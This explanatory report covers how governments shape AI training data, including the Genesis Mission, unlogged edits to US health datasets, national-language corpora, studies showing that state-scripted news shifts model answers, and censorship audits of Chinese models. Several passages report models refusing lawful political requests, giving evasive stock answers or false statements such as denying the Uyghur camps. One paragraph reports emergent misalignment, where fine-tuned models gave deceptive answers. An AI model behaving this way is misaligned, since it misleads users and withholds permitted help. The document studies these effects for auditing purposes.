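The Genesis Mission had a first-year cohort of 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies contributing to the mission's consortium. The programme's head, Darío Gil, has described a future "Internet of Science". In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he also disputed reports that his office was diverting research money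 to the mission.

In August 2026, the US Department of Energy started a project with companies, national laboratories and universities to develop open-weight models for science, according to DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026). Outsiders won't be able to tell from the weights alone what data the models were trained on.

Political influence over this data would probably come through selection, because other laboratories can check the measurements, as with China's AoCang corpus. The order requires the department to review its list of scientific challenges every year to match the administration's research priorities. If a field falls off the list, less effort might go into cleaning and connecting its data, and the models would then be less useful in that field even if all the data were correct.

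The procurement principles may apply to these models too. Under the December 2025 guidance, an agency that develops its own language model should document how it trained the model and how it considered truth-seeking and neutrality. The agency would have little to document about neutrality for a Genesis model that predicts the properties of materials, but it might have a good deal to document for a chatbot that summarises climate research.

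### Changes to health data that nobody logged

A supplier can also alter data after publishing it. Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, looked for such changes in federal health data and published the results in *The Lancet* in July 2025.

From agencies' dataset catalogues, the researchers took every entry from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Department of Veterans Affairs with a modification date between 20 January and 25 March 2025. *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms* (Dolan, 2025) describes how they removed duplicates and datasets that agencies refresh at least monthly, which left 232. For each one they found an older copy, usually in the Internet Archive, and used a word processor to highlight differences in wording.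 They then checked whether the agency had recorded the edit in the dataset's public change log.

A Lancet study found potentially substantive wording changes in 114 of 232 government health datasets, or 49%. In 106 of these, "sex" had replaced "gender". In four datasets, "non-medical factors" had replaced "social determinants of health". The edits affected how 89 datasets define or classify their data, for example in a column heading, and changed descriptions or tags in the other 25. Only 15 of the altered datasets included a note about the change, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*.

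One of them, a file on veterans' use of health care in 2021, had not changed for more than two years. On 5 March 2025, the department replaced "Gender" with "Sex" in the title, the description and a column heading, but the log still showed "No changes have been archived yet."

The 49% figure covers only datasets that an agency had modified during those nine weeks, so it doesn't show that agencies changed half of all federal health data. The sample may also be unrepresentative because many datasets had no archived copy to compare. Freilich and Kesselheim judged by hand which changes mattered, did not check the numbers in the tables, and could not examine earlier periods for similar edits.

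Some of the edits may have been improvements. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the new wording matched the "sex" label the agency had already used for the same data elsewhere. The missing log entries are harder to defend, because without them a researcher who sees a column labelled "sex" cannot tell whether the survey asked about sex or somebody later renamed an answer about gender.

The timing suggests a political cause. On 20 January, the president directed agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender". Only 4% of the changes came in late January, while 72% came in March. No agency has confirmed that it edited the datasets in response. Freilich and Kesselheim wrote only that the edits "might be politically motivated", according to Euronews (2025).

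About a hundred changed labels would probably make no measurable difference to a large language model trained on trillions of tokens. A specialised health model is more exposed, because it may learn directly from these tables and treat each column heading as correct. The study didn't test any AI model, so this remains a plausible risk. It does show that an official source can change the meaning of published data without leaving a public trace, even under a law that promotes open government data.

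Agencies have also removed data or stopped updating it. Nearly 13% of the CDC's online datasets disappeared after 21 January 2025, according to Public Health Post's *Why Is Federal Health Data Disappearing?*. After court filings, the agency restored some, including an index that helps officials plan for disasters, and others came back with altered terms. In a later study, Freilich and Jeremy Jacobs of Vanderbilt University identified 82 CDC databases that the agency had been updating at least monthly in early 2025. Mole (2026) reports in *Dozens of CDC vaccination databases have been frozen under RFK Jr* that the agency had stopped updating nearly half of them without notice or explanation, and that vaccination data was the most affected.

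Missing data can advance a government's policy, just as altered data can. *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government* (Freilich, Price and Kesselheim, 2025) cites two laws, from 1996 and 2003, that blocked data sharing and federal funding for research on gun violence. Public health officials believed the laws were meant to discourage agencies from collecting evidence of harm. A model trained on the resulting record would have less evidence about guns.

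### Public corpora for smaller languages

In Europe and much of Asia, governments get involved mainly to fund text and models that companies neglect. A company with customers worldwide has little commercial reason to fix a shortage of text like the one TildeOpen's developers faced in Latvian.

The European Union's largest effort of this kind is OpenEuroLLM, which started in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres. An EU programme provided about €20.6 million of its €37.4 million budget. The project aims to build a family of open models covering all the union's official languages, and to document the data and training methods. That would let a Maltese researcher, for example, check which Maltese texts the models were trained on.

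In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with roughly 40% of the data not in English. They published the weights, training code and data preparation scripts.

Many websites now carry instructions for AI crawlers to stay away, but older crawls contain pages saved before those instructions existed. The Swiss team behind Apertus applied the recent instructions to the older crawls as well and removed the pages they covered. This left less usable text but gave a hospital or ministry a firmer legal basis for using the model.

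The team also wrote a charter based on Swiss constitutional values, such as neutrality and consensus, and used it to guide the model's answers to contested questions. A publicly funded model can therefore reflect national values in a democracy too. Unlike with People's Daily Online's "standard answers", outsiders can read the charter, examine the training method and further train their own copy of the model to remove the charter's influence.

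National libraries hold decades of books and newspapers in one language. Norway's National Library has digitised much of its collection, trained models on it and released a large Norwegian corpus, though copyright limits how much it can share. Norwegian researchers in the Mímir project compared models trained with and without copyrighted works. Books and newspapers improved performance on Norwegian tests, but fiction may have lowered it. Results like these help a government decide whether to pay publishers for training rights. That decision gives the government influence over the corpus without requiring it to write or censor any text.

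India's government opened AIKosh, a platform for sharing datasets and models, in March 2025. It is more a catalogue than a single corpus, so developers have to assess each contributor separately. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has been assembling a "sovereign" training corpus from public-sector text. Taiwan has an unusual reason to do this, because most Chinese text online uses mainland China's simplified characters and vocabulary, and China's data standard classes Taiwanese text as foreign.

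Gulf governments have also supplied training data. In 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by Abu Dhabi, released RefinedWeb, about 600 billion tokens of filtered English web text that developers anywhere could use. Releasing an English corpus gives a small state a way to influence foreign models, but researchers can download the text and search it for signs of manipulation.

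| Country or bloc | What the state supplies or funds | What it certifies or forbids | Can outsiders inspect the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | General, party-media and scientific corpora | Limits unlawful or "unhealthy" content; requires filtering | Some datasets, but not the full filtering rules |
| United States | Federal scientific and health data | Sets accuracy and neutrality terms for models that agencies buy | Public datasets, yes; Genesis data, with vetting; vendors' corpora, usually no |
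| European Union | Money for OpenEuroLLM | No official doctrine for the corpus | That is the project's stated aim |
| Switzerland | Apertus, through public universities | Developers honour website opt-outs and publish a values charter | Yes, using published scripts |
| Norway | Digitised library text and models | Copyright restricts sharing | The released part |
| India | A platform for datasets and models | Terms differ by dataset | Varies |
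| Taiwan | Public-sector text | Unclear | Unclear |
| United Arab Emirates | Filtered English web text | Developers filtered for quality and adult content | The released part |

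## Does state-shaped text change what a model says?

The best evidence that state-shaped text changes what a model says comes from six linked studies that Waight and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. In one, they changed a model's answers by adding state-scripted news to its training. In the other five, they looked for signs of the same effect in public training data and in commercial chatbots. Other researchers have tested what happens when developers remove a subject from the training data.

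### Why official text can have so much influence

A model learns to predict its training text whether or not the text is true, and repetition strengthens the prediction. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, but they are more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times. If a hundred newspapers print the same script about a party congress, a model learns that description better than it would learn any one of a hundred different accounts.

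Censorship adds to this by removing other accounts. A model can't learn from an article that an editor withdrew, so where critical accounts are missing, the model is most likely to give the official one.

The language of a question also affects the answer. Models carry some knowledge from one language to another, but they tend to draw more on training text in the question's language. Chinese and English share few tokens, so answers in the two languages can differ a lot. A government that controls most of what people publish in its language can therefore influence answers in that language more than those in English.

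Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce online and spoken mostly in one country. This applies to harmless text too. In a side study, the team asked three models when children in 59 countries should receive various vaccines, using each country's main language. Where the official schedule differed from the American one, the models were more likely to give the official answer if few people outside the country spoke the language. But they still gave the American schedule between 51% and 69% of the time in such cases. The much larger amount of American text can evidently outweigh a local government's text, even when the question is in the local language.

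### How much official text do training corpora contain?

The first study measured state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl that includes about 190 million Chinese documents. It compared the dataset with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas and carries approved news.

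The team scored each document from 0 to 1 by how much its five-word sequences overlapped with those in the two collections, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched official text. Most shared passages with it rather than reprinting whole articles, often because a web page combined several items or an office had used the standard official wording. Only about 12% came from a known government or news website, so a blocklist of such sites would miss most of the matches.

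The researchers found about 41 times as many matches as pages from the Chinese Wikipedia site. This comparison somewhat understates Wikipedia's presence because it counts copies of official text on any site but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was still about 12 to 1.

The rate also depends heavily on the subject. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate of 1.64%, while documents that mention political leaders or institutions matched at rates from 3.3% to 24%. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website, gives the highest rate, almost 15 times the overall one, for documents about plenums, the full meetings of the party's Central Committee.

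### Why a small share can matter

Repeating a state corpus during training increases its share of the text a model trains on. Suppose a state supplies 50 billion tokens, the reported size of China's first basic corpus, and a developer includes them in a mixture of 15 trillion tokens, about the amount used for the Swiss model Apertus. The state's share is about 0.3%. If the developer uses the state corpus four times and everything else once, the model trains on 200 billion state tokens out of 15.15 trillion, and the state's share rises to about 1.3%.

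Both figures are averages over the whole mixture, including text unrelated to the state's politics, such as computer code, recipes and English court judgments. The mixture might contain 40 million tokens about a land protest in a remote province, 30 million of them in the state corpus. The state would then supply 75% of the text about the protest. If the state corpus were included four times, the state would supply 120 million of 130 million tokens, or 92%.

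These percentages measure how often the model is trained on the text, which is only a rough guide to influence. The fourth pass over a document probably adds less than the first, and a vivid eyewitness account might have more influence than its length suggests. Still, anyone judging a state corpus should ask for its share of the text on each sensitive subject and in each language. A supplier can truthfully say that its corpus is a tiny part of a model's training data even if that corpus is the source of nearly everything the model learned about a massacre or a border dispute.

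### Have commercial models learned this text?

The developers of commercial models might have filtered out official media before training. To find out, Waight and colleagues tested whether the models could reproduce it. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and a similar number typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending, allowing for small differences.

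Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the ordinary phrases. Under a stricter definition of a match, the rates fell by about half.

A model could also complete a phrase it had never seen if the ending was obvious. The team checked this by searching 9.5 million web documents for different endings to each phrase. Only one ending appeared for 44% of the ordinary phrases, compared with 6% of the official ones. The official phrases were therefore harder to guess, so the models had most likely seen them in training.

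This shows that the models' training data included official text, but not how much it included or whether that text changed the models' answers to political questions.

### What happened when researchers added scripted news?

The third study tested cause and effect. The team took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained three separate versions on:

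- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the first group by topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, after removing any that resembled official text

Each version then received the same post-training in English so that it could answer questions. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared the version's answer with that of a base model that had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favourable to China's government, leaders or institutions.

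After 6,400 training examples, the scripted-news version gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Each example held at most 512 tokens, so together they contained no more than about 3.3 million. Llama 2's original training data was roughly 600,000 times as large.

The researchers continued to 64,000 examples. By then, the versions differed widely, as their answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show.

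| Extra training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | China is autocratic, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | China is autocratic and led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | China is not autocratic; its political system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | China is not autocratic; it is a democratic country with a "people's democracy" |

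The scripted articles and both comparison groups of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the change came from Chinese text in general. The scripted articles had the largest effect, larger even than that of other articles from a controlled press on similar topics. This suggests that the scripts' wording or content mattered beyond the subjects they covered.

Individual answers did not always fit the overall pattern. Asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the version trained on ordinary web pages said they are and described a multi-party system. The version trained on unscripted news also called them fair but listed several problems. The "almost 80%" figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The team therefore had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and the scripted articles again had the largest effect.

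The change was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the added articles. It also appeared in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and somewhat less in Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese, which supports the idea that shared tokens help the effect spread across languages. Answers in English changed too, but less.

The experiment differs from commercial training in ways that probably make the effect look larger. The scripted news came last, and recent examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. Llama 2's training data also included little other Chinese text to offset the articles. When the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect shrank. They got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the finding isn't unique to Llama 2. They present the experiment as evidence that the mechanism is plausible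 and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

### Asking the same question in two languages

If official text influences commercial models in the same way, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese chose the more favourable answer in each pair. Both answers appeared in the same language, one translated, so the assistants did not know which question had been in Chinese.

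For questions about China, they chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which was no different from guessing. The team registered the plan for this test in advance, so it could not choose the measure after seeing the results.

The researchers then used AI models as judges so they could test more questions and chatbots. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In each company's pair, the larger, more capable model had the larger gap between languages.

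Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. If Chinese speakers simply wrote more politely about governments, the answers about all four countries should have been more favorable.

Questions written by researchers may differ from the ones people ask. The fifth study therefore used 822 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of these prompts and questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model's answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

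The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these conversations, almost half of the users wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. A slanted answer could end up in text that carries the user's name, and readers of that text would have even less reason to suspect where the slant came from.

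The sixth study looked beyond China. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, because one government's media policy could plausibly affect most of the text in such a language. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual rating by Reporters Without Borders.

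The less free a country's press, the more favourably models tended to describe its government when asked in the national language, as with Turkmen and Vietnamese. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern was clear for questions about institutions and whole countries but much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which often avoided judging politicians.

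### Could something else explain the pattern?

People may write favorably about their own country even when nobody censors them. That alone would not explain why the effect grows as press freedom falls, but the 37 countries also differ in ways other than press freedom. The six countries in the freest category (Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Estonia and Lithuania) are all Nordic or Baltic. They share wealth, high trust in government and much of their history, any of which might influence how people write about politics. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this study shows only a correlation, which is why they examined China in such detail.

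Another possible explanation for the gap between languages is that English-language media criticise authoritarian governments more than other media do, which would make answers in any other language look favourable by comparison. The team repeated the test on a sample of questions with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the comparison language. The team also asked the models about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. For these questions, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of less free countries were still somewhat more favourable to China.

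AI judges could be biased. For the questions in the fourth study, the researchers used a sample of human judgements to correct for this, and the results hardly changed.

Post-training is harder to rule out. A developer might teach a model to be more cautious in some languages or about some governments, but a model can also learn from ordinary text that criticising a ruler is illegal. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, tested ten commercial models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where those laws don't apply.

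Two of the ten models refused none of these requests, so developers can evidently avoid the problem. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write material about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning usually cited laws against insulting them. A government's criminal laws can therefore influence a model even if the training data contains none of that government's propaganda.

None of the six studies compares a commercial model with an identical one trained without state media, because only the developers could build that pair. The Llama 2 experiment shows that scripted news can cause the effect, and the language tests show that commercial models behave as if it had. It is reasonable to infer that it did, since the phrases the models recited show that they had probably seen the text, but the studies can't establish how much of the gap comes from official media. The researchers also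 say their measure of official text is imperfect and catches only some of the state's direct intervention in the media.

In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately targeted models, but they expect governments to do so in future.

### Do newer models show the same effect?

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and companies had retired most of the tested models by the time it came out. The team therefore repeated several of the tests on newer models.

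*Model Audit*, another page on the companion website, covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The original finding is therefore unlikely to have been specific to a few early chatbots.

However, the researchers had replaced the single judge with a panel of six AI judges and excluded any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%. Under the original rules, a refusal usually lost to a real answer, so it could make one language look less favourable without expressing any opinion. Excluding refusals gives a cleaner measure of slant but makes the new percentages harder to compare with the old ones.

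DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows that comparing a model's answers across languages can understate its bias. Its Chinese answer about China won only 59% of comparisons because its English answers were already strongly favourable, describing the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan. A model that repeated the party's position equally in every language would show no gap.

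To deal with this, *Cross-Model Audit* also compared different models in the same language. It combined thousands of paired judgements into one scale, much as a chess rating combines the results of many games. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with odds of winning a comparison about 40 times those of the average model. An auditor needs both tests, because a comparison of models could miss a bias that all of them share.

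The newer models in *Memorization Evidence* also recited more official text. But the researchers told only the newer models to continue each phrase without comment, which may explain some of the increase. Some of it is probably real, because larger models tend to memorise more.

*Cross-National Audit* reports that newer models still favour governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom. In this test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. DeepSeek's results therefore leave out many questions that its developers or regulators may have considered the most sensitive.

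### What if the text is missing?

A government can also influence a model by keeping text out of the corpus. The six studies can't separate the effect of censorship from that of propaganda, because China does both at once. Even the ordinary web pages in the Llama 2 experiment came largely from a censored internet, so the effect of state control may be larger than the difference between training on those pages and training on the scripted news.

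The clearest evidence on omission comes from research on preventing open-weight models from helping people build weapons. Some developers delete dangerous material before pretraining, then test whether further training can restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* and found that filtering withstood further training much better than safeguards added later. But the filtered models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it along with the question.

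*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, removing medical text and testing models of very different sizes. For the largest, the loss of medical ability was equivalent to a 7,000-fold reduction in computing power. Filtering individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than deleting whole documents, and the method became more effective as models grew. A censor with a good classifier could therefore remove a subject quite precisely, and users would see little sign of it in the model's general quality.

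Deleting text before training also has a longer-lasting effect than trying to make a finished model forget it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that further training could quickly undo such forgetting but took longer to undo filtering. In addition to filtering, they repeatedly adjusted a model during pretraining to make medical text less probable. With a billion parameters, this model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained only with filtering.

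Developers can also assume that some unwanted text will get through, and steer what the model learns from it into particular weights that they can delete later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that models needed as many further training steps to relearn knowledge removed this way as knowledge removed by strict filtering.

How hard it is to restore a filtered subject depends on what data is available. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Filtering made a model worse at predictions about viruses, and further training on a mixture of data restored only part of the lost performance. When the researchers trained the filtered model on the withheld data, no measurable loss remained.

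Laboratory researchers can do this because they keep the deleted data. The developer of a political model may not have that option. If a government has destroyed the only newspapers that reported a massacre, or locked them in an archive, the developer can't train on them. Foreign reports and exiles' memoirs can help, but they are often in another language and may influence local-language answers less. In the Torvanian example, the ministry could repair its corpus by adding the missing newspapers about the dam, but perhaps nobody else could.

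Political censorship also differs from these experiments because a censor usually removes one side of a dispute and keeps the other. Removing nearly all medical text produces a model that plainly knows little about medicine, but a model trained on one side of a dispute can still answer fluently and may sound well informed. None of these experiments deleted only one side, so we can't estimate from their figures how much doing so would change a model's answers.

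Technical filters can also remove one side by accident, since a quality filter could easily score a ministry's tidy press release higher than a protester's post full of local slang. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models with enough training tolerate low-quality text and even benefit from some of it. The experiments measured performance, not political balance, but they weaken the argument that developers must discard rough text to get a good model.

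### Effects beyond the subject of the data

Narrow training data can also change a model's behaviour on subjects not covered in the data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained chatbots on computer code with undisclosed security flaws. Some of the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming.

The scripted news in the Llama 2 experiment had a narrower effect, changing answers about China much more than answers about other countries. But Waight and colleagues asked only political questions, so they could not tell whether the model also became, for example, less willing to admit uncertainty or to question an official source on medicine. A developer who adds a state corpus would have to test for such changes separately.

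## What censorship has been measured in finished models?

Researchers measured the effect of Chinese censorship on language software before modern chatbots existed. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. One set was built from Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, and the other from Baidu Baike, a domestic encyclopedia that reviews every edit before publishing it. The two sets associated political words with different ideas. Blocking Wikipedia had also shrunk its audience and helped Baidu Baike grow. Developers increasingly trained on the censored encyclopedia, perhaps because it was larger.

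An odd answer from a chatbot has more possible causes than an odd result from an embedding, which can only reflect its corpus. A chatbot also goes through post-training, and the company that runs it may add filters.

### Four kinds of censorship effect

Auditors find four main kinds of censorship effect in chatbots: refusal, evasion, omission and false statement.

| Effect | Example from a Chinese model | How auditors score it | Main weakness |
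|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It apologises and declines to discuss Tiananmen Square | Search short replies for stock phrases, or use a human or AI judge | A cautious model may refuse for other reasons |
| Evasion | Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it declares that Taiwan has always belonged to China | A judge decides whether the reply addresses the question | Judges may disagree about partial answers |
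| Omission | Asked about internet censorship, it praises lawful management and never mentions blocked websites | Check the reply against a list of essential facts | The auditor chooses the list |
| False statement | It calls Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, a Japanese scientist | Compare the reply with a correct answer, or count the official claims it repeats | The model may simply not know |

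The last weakness is hard to fix because a model trained on almost no text about Liu Xiaobo might generate a false biography of him, as models do for many obscure people. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation when the error matches an official position. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes output from a DeepSeek model stating that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs.

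Many audits now use an AI model to judge answers. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), the judge labels each answer about Chinese politics as truthful, deceptive or a refusal, and scores its deceptiveness from 0 to 100. The judge receives only the question and the final answer, so the tested model's private reasoning can't influence the score.

### Refusals and errors in nine models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They chose the topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations because a model's answers vary.

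A reply counted as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule matched human and AI judgments more than 90% of the time. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five Llama and GPT models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed every key point. For a question about Gao Yu, for instance, the key points were that she was a journalist and that she was arrested. DeepSeek's answers missed every key point about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan's rate was 8.3%, within the GPT models' range, but it often refused to answer and was the most restrictive model in the study. An auditor who looked only at errors would have rated it as normal.

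The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general weakness at answering questions does not fully explain the larger gap on sensitive ones. Some refusals were about subjects that few people would call political. For example, DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

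The researchers chose their questions in June 2023 and tested models from 2023 and 2025, so these percentages don't describe the models that Chinese companies offer today.

### DeepSeek R1's stock answers

DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that on sensitive subjects R1 often skips the reasoning and gives a stock answer.

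The team identified 96 sensitive topics, mostly from articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. It gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and dropped any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. It needed this filter because many questions in an earlier public collection were requests for harmful help, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high had censored about 83% of that collection. The team then kept only the 10,030 questions that R1 censored.

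R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China for 97.3% of these questions and openly refused to answer 2.7%. An audit that searched only for apologies would have missed almost all of the censorship.

The team had discarded every question that R1 answered, so the figure of 10,030 doesn't measure how often R1 censors. To estimate that rate, the team generated 30 new questions for each of the 96 topics. R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 topics, including all 30 on 66 topics. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign.

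The team also translated the original questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. But the researchers saw no sign of censorship when they gave R1 the deleted articles and asked it to summarise or translate them.

### Tests by governments and think tanks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, scores models by the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that their answers agree with. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models it tested. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5% of the talking points when tested in English and 12% when tested in Chinese.

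CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the talking points, roughly the same as an updated version of R1, but its answers agreed with only 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these numbers don't show that Kimi was twice as censored as V3.1.

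This score measures repetition, so a model that omitted a massacre without praising anyone could still score zero. CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. Its announcement about DeepSeek quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The academic audits found the same general pattern with different questions, which makes CAISI's results easier to trust.

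For *The Party's AI* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) extended the tests to pictures, showing Chinese models politically sensitive images from a set of 200. It found several layers of visual censorship, according to StratNews Global's *China Turns AI Into Global Control Machinery*. A list of banned words doesn't work on a photograph of a protest, so censoring an image takes either a separate image filter or a model that has learned to avoid the subject.

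The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* tested China-linked models from ten companies in several languages and found that they steered users toward official narratives on religion and culture as well as on well-known forbidden subjects. An audit of censorship might miss the steering on religion and culture if it had no questions about, for example, temples.

### Models released in 2026

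The best recent test changes only the place named in a request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had one version set in Chinese cities such as Beijing, one in foreign cities such as Washington, and one in invented cities.

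The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request was about China. General caution can't explain this, because the activity was the same in every version of the request. They were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help someone express an opinion, even if the planned event supported the government. Research on Chinese social media had found that censors similarly tolerated much criticism but deleted posts that might lead people to gather in the streets.

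The models applied that rule less precisely than human censors did. They refused some criticism that involved no organising, although they could distinguish criticism from organising when asked to classify requests. In Chinese, they deflected more often than they refused, so counting only refusals would understate how much they withheld.

A broader comparison was less convincing. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But the comparison used only eight models, and about a quarter of all the ways to divide them into two equal groups produced a difference at least as large.

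*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that models that interpret images have also shifted from refusing to answer to recasting the subject. If that trend continues, falling refusal rates may be a sign of more skilful censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, found both "hard" censorship (refusal) and "soft" censorship (evasion).

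Two official evaluations from 2026, CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, don't give censorship scores. Both cover capabilities, and the GLM-5.2 report also covers security and safeguards.

### Restrictions in models from elsewhere

Models made outside China also show censorship effects, though weaker ones. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. It compared their answers to the same questions in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The two scripts express the same language, but much more of the simplified text online has passed through mainland censorship.

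To compare the answers, the team trained a classifier on articles from Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia. The classifier distinguished censored from uncensored news with 91% accuracy. The team also measured refusals, sentiment and word choice. Every model showed a statistically significant difference on at least one measure. Answers in simplified characters tended to be more neutral, less opinionated and closer to censored text.

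Passing at least one of several tests is a weak standard, and the people who use each script also have different writing habits. A mainland writer may choose a blander phrase out of custom. Still, the American developers were not legally required to follow Chinese content rules, so training data is a likelier source of the difference in their models than it would be in a Chinese model.

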